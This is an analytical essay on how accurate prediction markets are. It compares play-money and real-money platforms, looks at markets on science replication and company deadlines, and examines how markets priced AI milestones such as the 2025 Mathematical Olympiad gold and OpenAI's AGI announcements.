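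Real money can only reward people for what they know if they are allowed to trade, and one film shows how those restrictions may have made the forecasts worse. On the night before *Tears of the Sun* opened in 2003, the Iowa contract for takings above 60 million dollars was priced at 87 cents. The film took 41 million, and the contract that paid out had been on sale for about 3 cents. Anyone who knew better could have made more than 30 times their stake, but people in the film business could not trade unless they had a university post.

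### Refills, prizes and neglected contracts

If play-money influence follows skill, good forecasters should gradually accumulate more of the wealth, and prices should become more accurate as a site ages. Gruca and colleagues looked for this in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts of opening-weekend takings for 568 films. The average error fell from 37% in 1999 to 30% in 2000, but the improvement did not last, and the error rose to 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002.

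They attribute this to growth in the number of registered traders, which roughly tripled over the period. Each newcomer arrived with a free balance and no record, so the site kept giving money to uninformed traders while its better players were accumulating theirs. The newcomers gave skilled traders someone to profit from, but they may also have made it harder for those traders to correct the price. The test shows only that a growing site can dilute the sorting, not that the sorting fails.

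Refills have a similar effect. NewsFutures gave extra play money to anyone whose balance fell below a certain level, so a poor forecaster could keep trading indefinitely. But by the time of the football experiment, some skilled traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting sum, and their wealth may have far outweighed the refills.

Prizes can also distort prices by making rank matter more than profit, since many play-money sites reward the few players with the largest balances. An overpriced 5-cent contract loses money on average, but it has a small chance of multiplying the stake by 20. A player who is far down the rankings shortly before prizes are awarded may have no better way to win one. If enough players bet this way, long shots become overpriced. Dividing the prize in proportion to profit weakens this incentive, though players still share in gains without bearing losses.

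Traders can also lose interest. On a real-money exchange, anyone who notices a badly wrong price can make money by trading on it. The reward for correcting a play-money price is much smaller, and the price can stay wrong for weeks. An undergraduate who compared about 100 pairs of contracts on Manifold and Polymarket found several cases in which the Polymarket price moved and the Manifold price did not, including one about how many of SpaceX's Starship launches would reach space in 2024. Play money is therefore less useful for contracts that few people find entertaining, even if its best forecasters are very good.

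### The records of Hypermind and Manifold

Servan-Schreiber founded Hypermind in 2014, and its rules are close to those assumed in the case for play money. Everyone starts with the same balance, nobody gets a refill, and the best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their profits. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 questions settled between May 2014 and July 2026, with 981,180 trades. Servan-Schreiber is judging his own company, but Hypermind has published the price and outcome files, so others can check the work.

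Elections and geopolitics account for 70% of these questions, and most of the questions ran for months or years. On questions with two possible answers, Hypermind's average Brier score was about 0.125, half the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. On the yes-or-no questions among them, it was 0.111. The report compares that score with that of a naive forecaster who is always certain that nothing will happen, which is easy to beat. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who knows that 38% of these yes-or-no questions end in "yes" and always predicts 38%, which would score about 0.236. Hypermind's prices clearly carried information, although the average includes the last days of each question, when the answer was often obvious.

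Servan-Schreiber compared Hypermind with the real-money exchanges using scores from Brier.fyi, an independent site that grades forecasting platforms. He took each price halfway through the time the question was open.

| Measure | Hypermind (play money) | Polymarket (real money) | Kalshi (real money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a Brier score | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Brier score, each platform's own mix of subjects | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
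| Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Average calibration error, full record | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |

Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three platforms' scores are in the same range, and the figures don't support a stronger claim. The platforms rarely listed the same questions. Economic questions make up 21% of Hypermind's mix, so they count heavily in the adjustment, but Kalshi's score for them comes from about 13 contracts. The comparison also depends on how questions with many possible answers are treated. Giving each of five equal candidates a 20% chance produces an average score of 0.16, while giving each of two equal candidates a 50% chance produces 0.25, though neither forecast shows more insight. A platform that lists more contests with many candidates will look better for that reason alone. On the other hand, Hypermind's questions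 tended to run longer, so the halfway price was often recorded further ahead of the outcome.

The calibration figures cover different subjects. About 88% of the Kalshi contracts in this comparison were priced between 45 and 50 cents. Most of these were short-lived and close to coin tosses, and they dominate Kalshi's average. Le found a much larger gap, 11.7 points, for Kalshi's political contracts, which are closer in subject to Hypermind's questions. The methods differ, but the figures give no sign that real money made political prices better calibrated.

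In his article on the wager, Servan-Schreiber also compares forecasts of four political events from 2016 and 2017: the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt, a real-money exchange that limited how much each trader could stake, and 17% more accurate than Betfair, which had no such limit. Most of the outcomes were upsets, so a market would have scored well just by being less sure of the favourites. PredictIt and Betfair were about equally accurate, which weakly suggests that larger stakes add little accuracy on heavily reported elections.

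Manifold is a looser play-money market, and many of its questions attract few traders. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) examined its settled yes-or-no questions and found that three days after a question opened, prices overstated the chance of "yes" by about 8 percentage points on average. The gap shrank to about 6 points halfway through and to 1 point by three days before settlement.

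Part of that lean comes from an unusual group of 6,082 questions about New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16.3% ended in "yes". Early prices on them had a Brier score of about 0.174, worse than the 0.136 from giving every resolution a 16.3% chance. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports the same optimism on a play-money platform where users bet on whether people would achieve their own goals. Friends and strangers may like to encourage each other when no real money is at stake.

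The post's filters add to the problem. Its author removed questions that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders, about a third of the total. A commenter objected that nobody knows these facts when a question opens. Filtering on them can make early prices look too high. For example, a question on whether something will happen by December usually settles as soon as it happens. The filter drops the question if that occurs in the first week and keeps it otherwise, so some correct forecasts of "yes" are lost. The author accepted the objection and decided to hide the post after finding that every fix made the results hard to interpret.

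The same caution applies to the post's finding most relevant to long-range forecasting. On questions that lasted about a year, prices from the first few days were barely more accurate than the base rate for such questions. But that base rate was calculated from outcomes known only afterwards, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. The finding that accuracy rises with the amount traded, up to about 10,000 units of Manifold's currency, is less surprising and probably more reliable.

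### Comparisons on the same questions

Matching questions across platforms removes much of this problem. *Calibration City*, by Brier.fyi's developer, wasabipesto, describes an early set of 931 linked markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi had the best overall score, though only by a few percent, and Manifold ranked low. No platform won on every subject. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, while Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, did best on science.

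The undergraduate with the paired contracts planned a stricter test. It would use at least 150 pairs with identical settlement rules, compare their prices a week before settlement, and check whether Polymarket's advantage was larger than randomly swapping the prices within pairs would produce. Manifold traders put the chance of a significant win for Polymarket at 55%. Some of them expected the result to depend on a few neglected contracts where the two prices were far apart.

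*Manifold Markets isn't very good* also cites a forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which Manifold's prices did worse than a plain average of forecasts made without trading by the same number of people. If wealth on Manifold had tracked skill closely, weighting people by wealth should have beaten counting them equally. One contest cannot settle the point, but the result counts against the strongest argument for play money as Manifold practised it.

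### Slow questions that need research

AI milestones differ from football in both respects that made play money look good there. The first is the speed of feedback. A NewsFutures trader got 208 results in 14 weeks. If ten AI contracts settled each year, a trader would need about two decades to get as many. Until then, her influence would depend mostly on her starting balance and on what she had won elsewhere. Large winnings on elections show some general skill at forecasting, but they are weak evidence that a trader can judge how soon AI systems will beat a benchmark.

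The second is the lack of a ready-made forecast to copy. Bookmakers price every football game, and few people would learn much by studying a single game for a month. Someone who wants a better estimate of an AI milestone may have to read technical papers, follow training costs and examine how the test works. The results from iPredict and from Rosenbloom and Notz suggest that real money helps on this kind of question. Neither study offers direct evidence about events many years away, and in both the advantage came from comparisons where traders could earn something by being right.

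Using real money is therefore not enough to make an exchange's forecasts better. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is on sport, and that money pays for research on sport. Nobody has a reason to spend a month researching an AI contract on the same exchange when only a few hundred dollars are on offer. The contract's price may be no better than one from a busy play-money market, and a real-money trader also has to tie up cash until the contract pays out.

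Hypermind's record comes closest to the time horizons that matter for forecasting AI, and it shows that a well-run play-money market can be informative on questions open for months or years. But only 4% of its questions, about 46 in 12 years, were on science, technology or health. Its traders could also draw on polls, diplomatic reporting and decades of past elections, which is much more evidence than anyone has about a capability no machine has yet shown.

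## Have markets on science and technology been accurate too?

Few markets have dealt with questions as distant as those on AI, so anyone who trusts their prices there relies mostly on results from other subjects. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Prediction markets have been accurate on elections, films and sport.
2. They were accurate because of how trading works, whatever the kind of event.
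3. AI milestones have what trading needs in order to work.
4. Therefore, prices on AI milestones deserve similar trust.

Prediction markets have been broadly accurate, although their best results came shortly before the outcome and simple models were often nearly as good. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews the accuracy studies and concludes that markets work "remarkably well across many domains, whatever the precise theoretical justification". That is a fair summary of the record, but we need to know why markets work before extending it to AI. If they do well on football because traders can look up years of results, they may do badly on a subject with no such history.

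The best evidence that trading itself makes markets accurate comes from the laboratory. The same review cites experiments from 1988 in which Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found that trading pooled people's information efficiently. The traders were betting on artificial events, so knowledge of sport or politics can't explain the result. But the experimenters had given the traders information to pool. Traders on a real exchange may have little, as with the contracts on weapons in Iraq.

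Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that markets work better on widely discussed events, where traders can disagree about how to interpret public information (quoted in Decision Science News' *The Power of Predictive Markets*). The table lists this and other features that help a market.

| What helps a market | Elections, films and sport | AI milestones several years away |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Many, often going back decades | Earlier milestones, but few close matches |
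| Public data | Polls, team records, cinema screenings | Published test scores, but little about unreleased systems |
| A fixed date | Yes | A contract can name a deadline, but the event may come at any time or never |
| Knowledge spread over many people | Yes | Partly, though staff at a few companies know much more than others |
| An undisputed outcome | Nearly always | Depends on the contract's wording |

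AI milestones therefore have only some of the features that helped markets elsewhere. The table can't show how much each missing feature matters, but markets on science and technology offer some evidence, because many of their questions lack the same features.

### Play-money claims on the Foresight Exchange

The economist Robin Hanson argued for betting on scientific questions in his paper *Could Gambling Save Science?*. The Foresight Exchange put the idea into practice with play money, and Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) tested its prices in a letter to *Science*. They took 161 claims that had settled and sorted them into six groups by their price 30 days before they expired. They then compared each group's average price with the share of its claims that came true.

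Prices were close to the share of claims that came true. Of the claims priced around 20 cents, roughly one in five came true. Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science* reproduces the passage of the letter on whether people can rely on such prices, where the answer given is "To an extent, yes".

That caution was sensible, because the sample was small. Six equal groups would hold about 27 claims each. If the true rate in one group were 20%, the observed share could easily fall between 5% and 35%. The test would have detected very large errors in the prices, but not errors of 10 percentage points.

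The short horizon matters more for AI. A February 2001 press release on *The Power of Play*, the longer report on the same research, gives prices for three more distant events. Traders saw a 77% chance that physicists would confirm the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, by 2005, a 14% chance of an HIV cure by 2005, and a 50% chance of a moon base by 2025. None of these happened in time. People were still betting on whether the particle would be found when *How to Determine the Probability of the Higgs Boson Detection* (2009) appeared, and physicists did not announce its discovery until 2012.

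The average Brier score for the three forecasts is

(0.77² + 0.14² + 0.50²) / 3 = 0.29,

which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three examples from a press release prove little. Even if all three prices were right and the events independent, there was a 10% chance that none would happen.

The Higgs claim shows that a test of prices 30 days before the deadline can miss earlier errors. By then, anyone following the news could see that a confirmed discovery was very unlikely to arrive in time. A sensible price would have been close to zero and would have scored as a good forecast. The results would not have included the 77% price from years earlier.

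The published chart also pools scientific and social questions, so it gives no separate result for AI.

### Will a published study replicate?

Markets on replication are a more careful test. Replicating a study means repeating it with new participants to see whether the result recurs. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. The traders were psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors, and each received $100 for two weeks of trading. In nearly every market, a contract paid $1 if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Nobody could trade on a replication they were helping to run.

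The teams had finished 41 of the replications when the paper appeared, and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets were correct for 29 of the 41, or 71%. Participants had also estimated the probabilities themselves before trading began, and their average estimate was correct for 23 of 40 studies, or 58%. Giving more weight to people who described themselves as experts lowered that to 20 of 40.

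Someone who expected every replication to fail would have been right 61% of the time, but few people knew beforehand that failures would be so common. The traders certainly didn't expect it. Their prices averaged 55 cents, while only 39% of the studies replicated. Dreber and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

chance of replication = −0.167 + 0.995 × price.

A study priced 10 cents higher than another was about 10 points more likely to replicate, as it should be. But at every price level, prices were about 17 points too high on average, so a study priced at 70 cents had only a 53% chance of replicating. With 41 studies, the researchers could not rule out that this overpricing was due to chance.

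*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) later combined these markets with three similar projects, including a 2016 project on economics experiments by Colin Camerer and co-authors. The psychology row leaves out one study that lacked survey answers, so it has 40.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
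| Economics (Camerer and co-authors) | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Psychology, repeated at many laboratories | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Social science from *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The larger sample confirms that traders were too optimistic. Prices averaged 63 cents, but 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. According to *Predicting replicability*, only three of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents replicated, while 47 of the 72 with higher prices (65%) did. In economics, the market did no better than assuming that every finding would replicate.

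The markets' lead over the surveys is smaller than the hit rates suggest. Market prices had a 0.58 correlation with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for survey averages, so the two were almost equally good at separating sound findings from weak ones. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys. The markets did better mainly because trading moved forecasts further from 50%. Correcting both sets of forecasts for their optimism and spread in hindsight would have brought both scores to about 0.17. The traders also had up to two weeks after the survey to reconsider.

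These results are still encouraging for markets on technical subjects. A few dozen researchers trading with small stakes produced informative prices without bookmakers' odds to copy, although most of that information was also available by asking the researchers directly.

### Why dating a discovery is harder

Replication suits prediction markets for several reasons. Traders could read the original paper and see how strong its statistical evidence was, and Gordon and colleagues found that this strength was related to whether a finding replicated. Dreber's team chose replications due to finish within about two months. A team had already agreed to run each experiment, so traders only had to predict the result.

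To forecast when a discovery will happen, you also have to forecast the work behind it, including who pays for it, how many attempts fail and whether a better method comes along. *Immanuel Kant on Supersymmetry* (2010) describes Intrade contracts on the discovery of supersymmetric particles, which some theories in physics predict but nobody had observed. Traders could bet on a discovery by the end of 2010, 2011 or 2013. A series like this gives a rough forecast of the date. If the 2011 contract cost 10% of its full payout and the 2013 contract cost 25%, the prices would imply a 15% chance of a discovery in 2012 or 2013. Physicists had not found such a particle by the end of 2013.

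Disagreements about the pace of progress also grow with the horizon. Suppose a discovery has the same chance h of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. Its chance of arriving within T years is then

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

One trader thinks h, the yearly chance of a discovery, is 5%, and another thinks it is 10%. Their forecasts differ by 5 points for the coming year but by 25 points for the next ten years, where the formula gives 40% and 65%. A year without a discovery does little to settle their disagreement, since both thought that outcome at least 90% likely. In the replication markets, by contrast, one round of experiments produced dozens of results.

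### Deadlines and sales inside companies

Company markets come closer to this problem, because traders in some bet on whether engineers will finish a product on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at several firms, including Google and Ford. Google let all its employees trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly targets, such as launching a product by an announced date or reaching a certain number of users. They traded in an artificial currency and converted their balances into raffle tickets, with prizes worth $10,000 a quarter.

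Prices in Google's prediction market were roughly calibrated but had an optimistic bias, which had disappeared by the end of the period studied. More experienced traders bet against the bias and earned higher returns, and traders who had done well in the past went on to trade more. Advocates of play money hope for this sorting by skill, although here it relied on new results every quarter.

Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They were more likely to bet on success and made no systematic profit. Long-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters did better, perhaps because they knew the company well without having a stake in each project.

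The markets could reveal bad news. At a company meeting, a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a leader for an important new project. Traders had rated the chances of a hire very low, and the executive joked that he was shocked by the lack of flattery. Managers then changed their plans and made the hire the following quarter.

Google had no formal forecasts for its deadlines, so nobody can tell whether the markets beat what managers privately expected. Traders also had a useful starting point, because Google advised staff to set targets they would meet 65% of the time.

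Ford employees traded on weekly sales of six vehicle models over 13 weeks, while an expert forecaster at the company predicted the same figures. The market's average squared error was 25% lower than the forecaster's, which means its typical error was about 13% smaller. With so few weeks of data, a difference this large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.104).

Ford's other markets were less successful. Traders bet on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would win enough support from a focus group. Contracts below about 70 cents were substantially overpriced, and features that divided the employees almost never reached the required level of support. Traders judging a new feature had less evidence than sales forecasters, who could look at the previous weeks' sales of the same model. Employees may also have liked the company's ideas more than its customers did. These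 markets ended before anyone could tell whether traders would learn from their mistakes.

Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the wider record of company markets as mixed. Even the successes at Google and Ford were on questions that resolved within weeks or a few months, so traders quickly found out when they were wrong.

### SciCast

A more ambitious attempt to forecast technology began in 2013, when the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a market called SciCast. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, SciCast had more than 700 questions and over 10,000 participants. For example, they forecast when someone would demonstrate a working graphene antenna and what Google Glass would cost when it went on general sale.

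Forecasters could also link questions on SciCast. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives the example of a link between honeybees and cherries. If forecasters raised their estimate of how many bee colonies would die over the winter, the system would automatically lower its forecast for the cherry harvest. A similar link could let news about one technology change the forecast for another that depends on it.

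IARPA states that independent testing found that SciCast exceeded "current accuracy benchmarks" by up to 40%. This claim is hard to use because IARPA doesn't name the benchmarks, and "up to" describes the best result, so the average could be much lower.

The project was also too short to test its long-range forecasts. In early 2014, its forecasters gave Amazon a slightly better than 50% chance of making deliveries by drone before the end of 2017. But IARPA's programme was due to end in June 2015, two and a half years before the question could resolve as "no".

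### Thicke's objection

The philosopher Michael Thicke argues that prediction markets suit questions that will soon have a decisive answer, while scientific questions often can't be settled quickly or decisively. The markets described above fit his account well, since they succeeded mostly on questions with a clear answer a few weeks or months away.

The replication markets show how much can depend on the wording. Their contracts paid out on the result of a statistical test, but scientists usually want to know whether the hypothesis is true. Dreber and colleagues tried to get from one to the other. In outline, suppose the hypothesis has a probability p of being true, and the replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A false hypothesis would still pass about 2.5% of the time by luck, so

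price = 0.9p + 0.025 × (1 − p).

A price of 55 cents then implies that p is 60%. Using each study's own figures, the researchers estimated that the median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the first experiment and 56% after it. A successful replication raised the median to 98%.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), a blog post named after the study, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to this step. He liked the idea of the markets, but he thinks calling such hypotheses "true" or "false" generally has no real meaning. An effect might be tiny, or appear in some groups and not others. If Gelman is right, the prices could forecast the experiments' results very well without giving the probability of anything beyond those results.

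The best reply to Thicke is that organisers can break a large question into smaller ones that an experiment or a measurement can settle, and run markets on those. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many studies, then choosing a few at random to replicate once trading has closed. Traders would have a reason to price every study carefully, because any of them might be chosen, and the organisers would pay for only a few replications.

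This reply answers the complaint about decidability better than the one about time. Many AI milestones are easier to decide than a theory in psychology, because a contract can name a test and the score a system must reach. But random selection can't make an event ten years away happen sooner. Organisers could instead list contracts on smaller steps due within a year, which would give traders regular feedback. Someone would still have to judge how much evidence each step gives about the distant milestone, and the short contracts would not reward anyone for getting that judgement right.

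## How have markets on AI questions done so far?

Exchanges list contracts on AI, mostly with deadlines a year or two away. The best-documented ones concern the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. In July 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score on that year's problems. Just beforehand, the price of a play-money contract with about 2,900 traders implied a roughly 40% chance of this.

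### A bet on an Olympiad gold

The contract grew out of a public bet. In February 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared their forecasts for an AI winning gold at an Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. They agreed that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given it about twice the probability Christiano had, and log₂(16/8) = 1.

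Christiano's first guess had been much lower. He raised it within a week, without any news about AI, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later attributed the low guess to a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine. He wrote that progress in mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned the bet into a play-money contract that would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an early trader describes pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% gave the eventual result a much higher probability than either man did, and was five times Christiano's 8%. But a price that one person can move by 18 points reflects few people's opinions, so this is weak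 evidence of foresight.

The table gives later prices where dated copies of the contract or traders' comments record them.

| When | Price | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | The bet |
| Autumn 2024 | About 70% | Google DeepMind's silver-medal score in July, then a new OpenAI reasoning model |
| Early 2025 | 81% to 85% | More reasoning models from OpenAI |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | Start of the 2025 contest |
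| Just before OpenAI's announcement | About 40% | No public sign of a gold |

The last figure, from a comment on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), means that the price moved away from the truth as the contest approached. The squared error was 0.02 at 85%, 0.30 at 45%, and 0.36 at 40%. Bürgi and colleagues found the opposite on Kalshi, where prices became more accurate each day as closing approached.

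Traders had some good reasons to sell. In spring 2025 they learned that leading language models had scored under 5% on the US contest that helps select Olympiad contestants, although a newer Google model soon scored about 25%. Some had also been betting on a looser rule. In early 2025 a Manifold trader argued that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Christiano replied that he would judge only on the 2025 contest, which ruled out a payout based on the 2024 problems. Others worried that nobody would make a serious attempt. One Manifold trader had suggested that DeepMind might find it too expensive to run its system on the 2025 problems.

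The result also depended partly on luck. Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything they had done. If the set had included one more hard problem, both companies might have missed gold. Traders in June could not have known how hard the problems would be, so a price near 50% was reasonable even for someone who understood the systems well.

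At least one forecaster did better than the price. Before the contest, Greg Burnham gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised system for formal proofs, would win gold. Nearly all of that chance depended on the contest having few hard combinatorics problems. He was right about how a system could win gold, but the systems that did were general language models, which he had not expected to write good proofs so soon.

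### One result and several payouts

Olympiad coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its own. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that companies could improve such scores in many ways, such as by submitting the best of several attempts, and he declined to comment on results whose methods nobody had disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules had already dealt with much of this. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report whichever won.

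A trader who had bet on a gold medal later reported a profit on Manifold's contract, so it appears to have paid "yes". Polymarket's real-money contract appears to have paid "no". According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of trades on the Polymarket contract, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million, and in the last trades "yes" cost 0.1 cents and "no" cost 99.9 cents.

The difference came from the detailed terms. Polymarket's contract was on whether "any AI" would get a gold medal, but it named two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, as its sources. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest. OpenAI's system was an unreleased research model, and Google planned to give its system to a few trusted testers first.

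This also explains most of a price gap that looks like a disagreement about AI. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* noted that real-money prices were around 30% when Manifold's were around 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI. If gold had a 70% chance, and the open-source condition had a 43% chance of being met in that case, the correct price for those contracts would be 30 cents, since 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30. The gap is therefore not evidence about whether real money or play money produced the better forecast.

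Other Manifold contracts split in the same way. The one with the comment about real-money prices allowed closed systems but required a result within a month of the contest, under the same time limits as human contestants and without internet access. Its price fell from 51% on 24 May to 44% on 1 July and 38% on 9 July, according to Manifold. Google's result met those conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled "no" on 29 July because the winning systems were not available to the public.

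Manifold had also tried a version with cash prizes, but cancelled it on 9 December 2024, well before the contest, and lists the outcome as "N/A". The company explained that it had converted the original in haste and that the settlement rules were not good enough for a contract with cash at stake. So the question with the longest price history continued only as a play-money market, where a vague rule did less harm.

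The next table lists contracts on AI milestones whose deadlines have passed or whose outcomes are known. The prices are from whatever dates were available in the records.

| Question | Platform and stakes | Earlier prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Manifold, play money | 81–85% in early 2025, 45% on 12 July | Gold score in July; apparently settled "yes" |
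| AI gold on the 2025 problems, reported by 20 August | Manifold, play money | 51% on 24 May, 38% on 9 July | Gold score in July |
| AI gold in 2025, judged by two outside competitions | Polymarket, real money | About 30%, by a trader's account | Apparently settled "no" |
| AI gold at six other science Olympiads by the end of 2025 | Manifold, play money | 31–58% on 22 July | Priced at 4–7% in February 2026 |
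| OpenAI announces artificial general intelligence in 2025 | Polymarket, real money | 27% in early 2025 | No announcement |
| OpenAI announces artificial general intelligence in 2025 | Kalshi, real money | 24% in early 2025 | No announcement |

The table has far too little data for a calibration test. The first three rows depend on the same contest, and the last two on the same company's announcements. The rows also come from contracts that attracted enough attention to be documented, so they may be unusual.

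Polymarket listed a similar Olympiad contract for 2026 with the same two outside sources. It traded at 82 cents on 12 June, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, though only about $6,000 had been traded. A month later, several AI systems scored a perfect 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Traders holding "yes" were right that AI could do the mathematics, but they still needed one of the two named competitions to recognise a winner by the end of the year.

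### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

In 2021 Hypermind ran a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. Within a year, scores on MATH had risen much faster than the forecasters predicted. One of the first comments on Manifold's Olympiad contract linked to a review of those forecasts, so traders there had an early warning that predictions of progress in mathematics could be too low.

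Alexander Wei made a similar mistake in the same year. His doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. When the forecast came due, he was working at OpenAI and announced the Olympiad gold. He estimated that a top human needs about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem.

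Forecasts for the Olympiad itself also predicted too late a date for the first AI gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median predictions for that date.

| Forecast made in | Median date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 years late |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 years late |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 years late |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 year late |

The forecasters did correct their forecast, mostly in a single year, but the 2021 median would have been useless to anyone planning for 2025. A test that began 12 months before the event would have missed this larger early error, because by then the forecast was off by only a year.

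Forecasters sometimes expect AI to reach milestones sooner than it does. In July 2025, prices for the six other science Olympiads added up to 2.6 expected golds, but by February traders thought it unlikely that AI had won even one under the contracts' rules. Those contracts had only 16 traders in July. Excitement over the mathematics result probably raised their prices, even though somebody still had to run a system on the physics or chemistry problems and report the score.

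### Prices on the arrival of AGI

The most ambitious contracts are on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Real-money exchanges have avoided judging directly whether AGI has arrived. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and Polymarket's also depends on an announcement by OpenAI or its representative.

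Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives Kalshi's prices on 3 April 2026. Because the contract has several deadlines, the prices also imply a chance that OpenAI achieves AGI in each period between deadlines.

| Deadline | Price | Added since the previous deadline | Implied yearly chance if no announcement yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15 points | 20% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 11 points | 13% |
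| Before 2030 | 44% | 18 points | 13% |

The second row divides the 11-point rise by the 85% chance that OpenAI makes no announcement before 2027, which gives a yearly chance of 13%. The last row covers two years. At 13% a year, the chance of still having no announcement after those two years is 0.74 × 0.87² = 56%, which matches the 44% price for an announcement. After 2026, the prices look like those of traders who expect a steady yearly chance, which may be sensible if they don't know when an announcement will come. The 2030 price therefore adds little information to the 2028 price.

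Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades by 11 June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. That is less than a tenth of the trading on Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad contract, although an AGI announcement would be much bigger news. About $9,000 was available to trade against at the time, so one moderately wealthy person could probably have moved the price a lot.

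Manifold lists contracts on AGI itself, but their definition leaves the creator more room for judgement. In early 2025 its traders gave a 14% chance of AGI by the end of that year, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These prices are over a year older than Kalshi's, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

In the same months of 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27% and 24%, well above Manifold's 14% for AGI arriving at all. An announcement could not be more likely than AGI itself if everyone agreed on what AGI means and OpenAI would announce it only if it were true. Traders may have thought OpenAI would claim AGI early, for publicity. The favourite-longshot bias on real-money exchanges would also raise the prices of unlikely events. In either case, someone who read Polymarket's 27 cents as the chance of AGI in 2025 would have misunderstood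 what traders believed.

Many larger questions may not be on the real-money exchanges. In *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column, the blogger Scott Alexander lists questions that he thinks important disagreements depend on, including whether current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intend. He notes that some are far in the future and some are hard to settle, and suggests that exchanges have little reason to work on these problems while sports betting is so profitable.

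### No separate calibration figure in the main studies

The main calibration studies don't report a separate result for AI. Le compared six subjects on Kalshi, none of which was AI. Asterisk analysed 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that could be useful to decision-makers, of which 5,703 had settled, but its published accuracy trends combine AI with the other subjects. It scored prices only at 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

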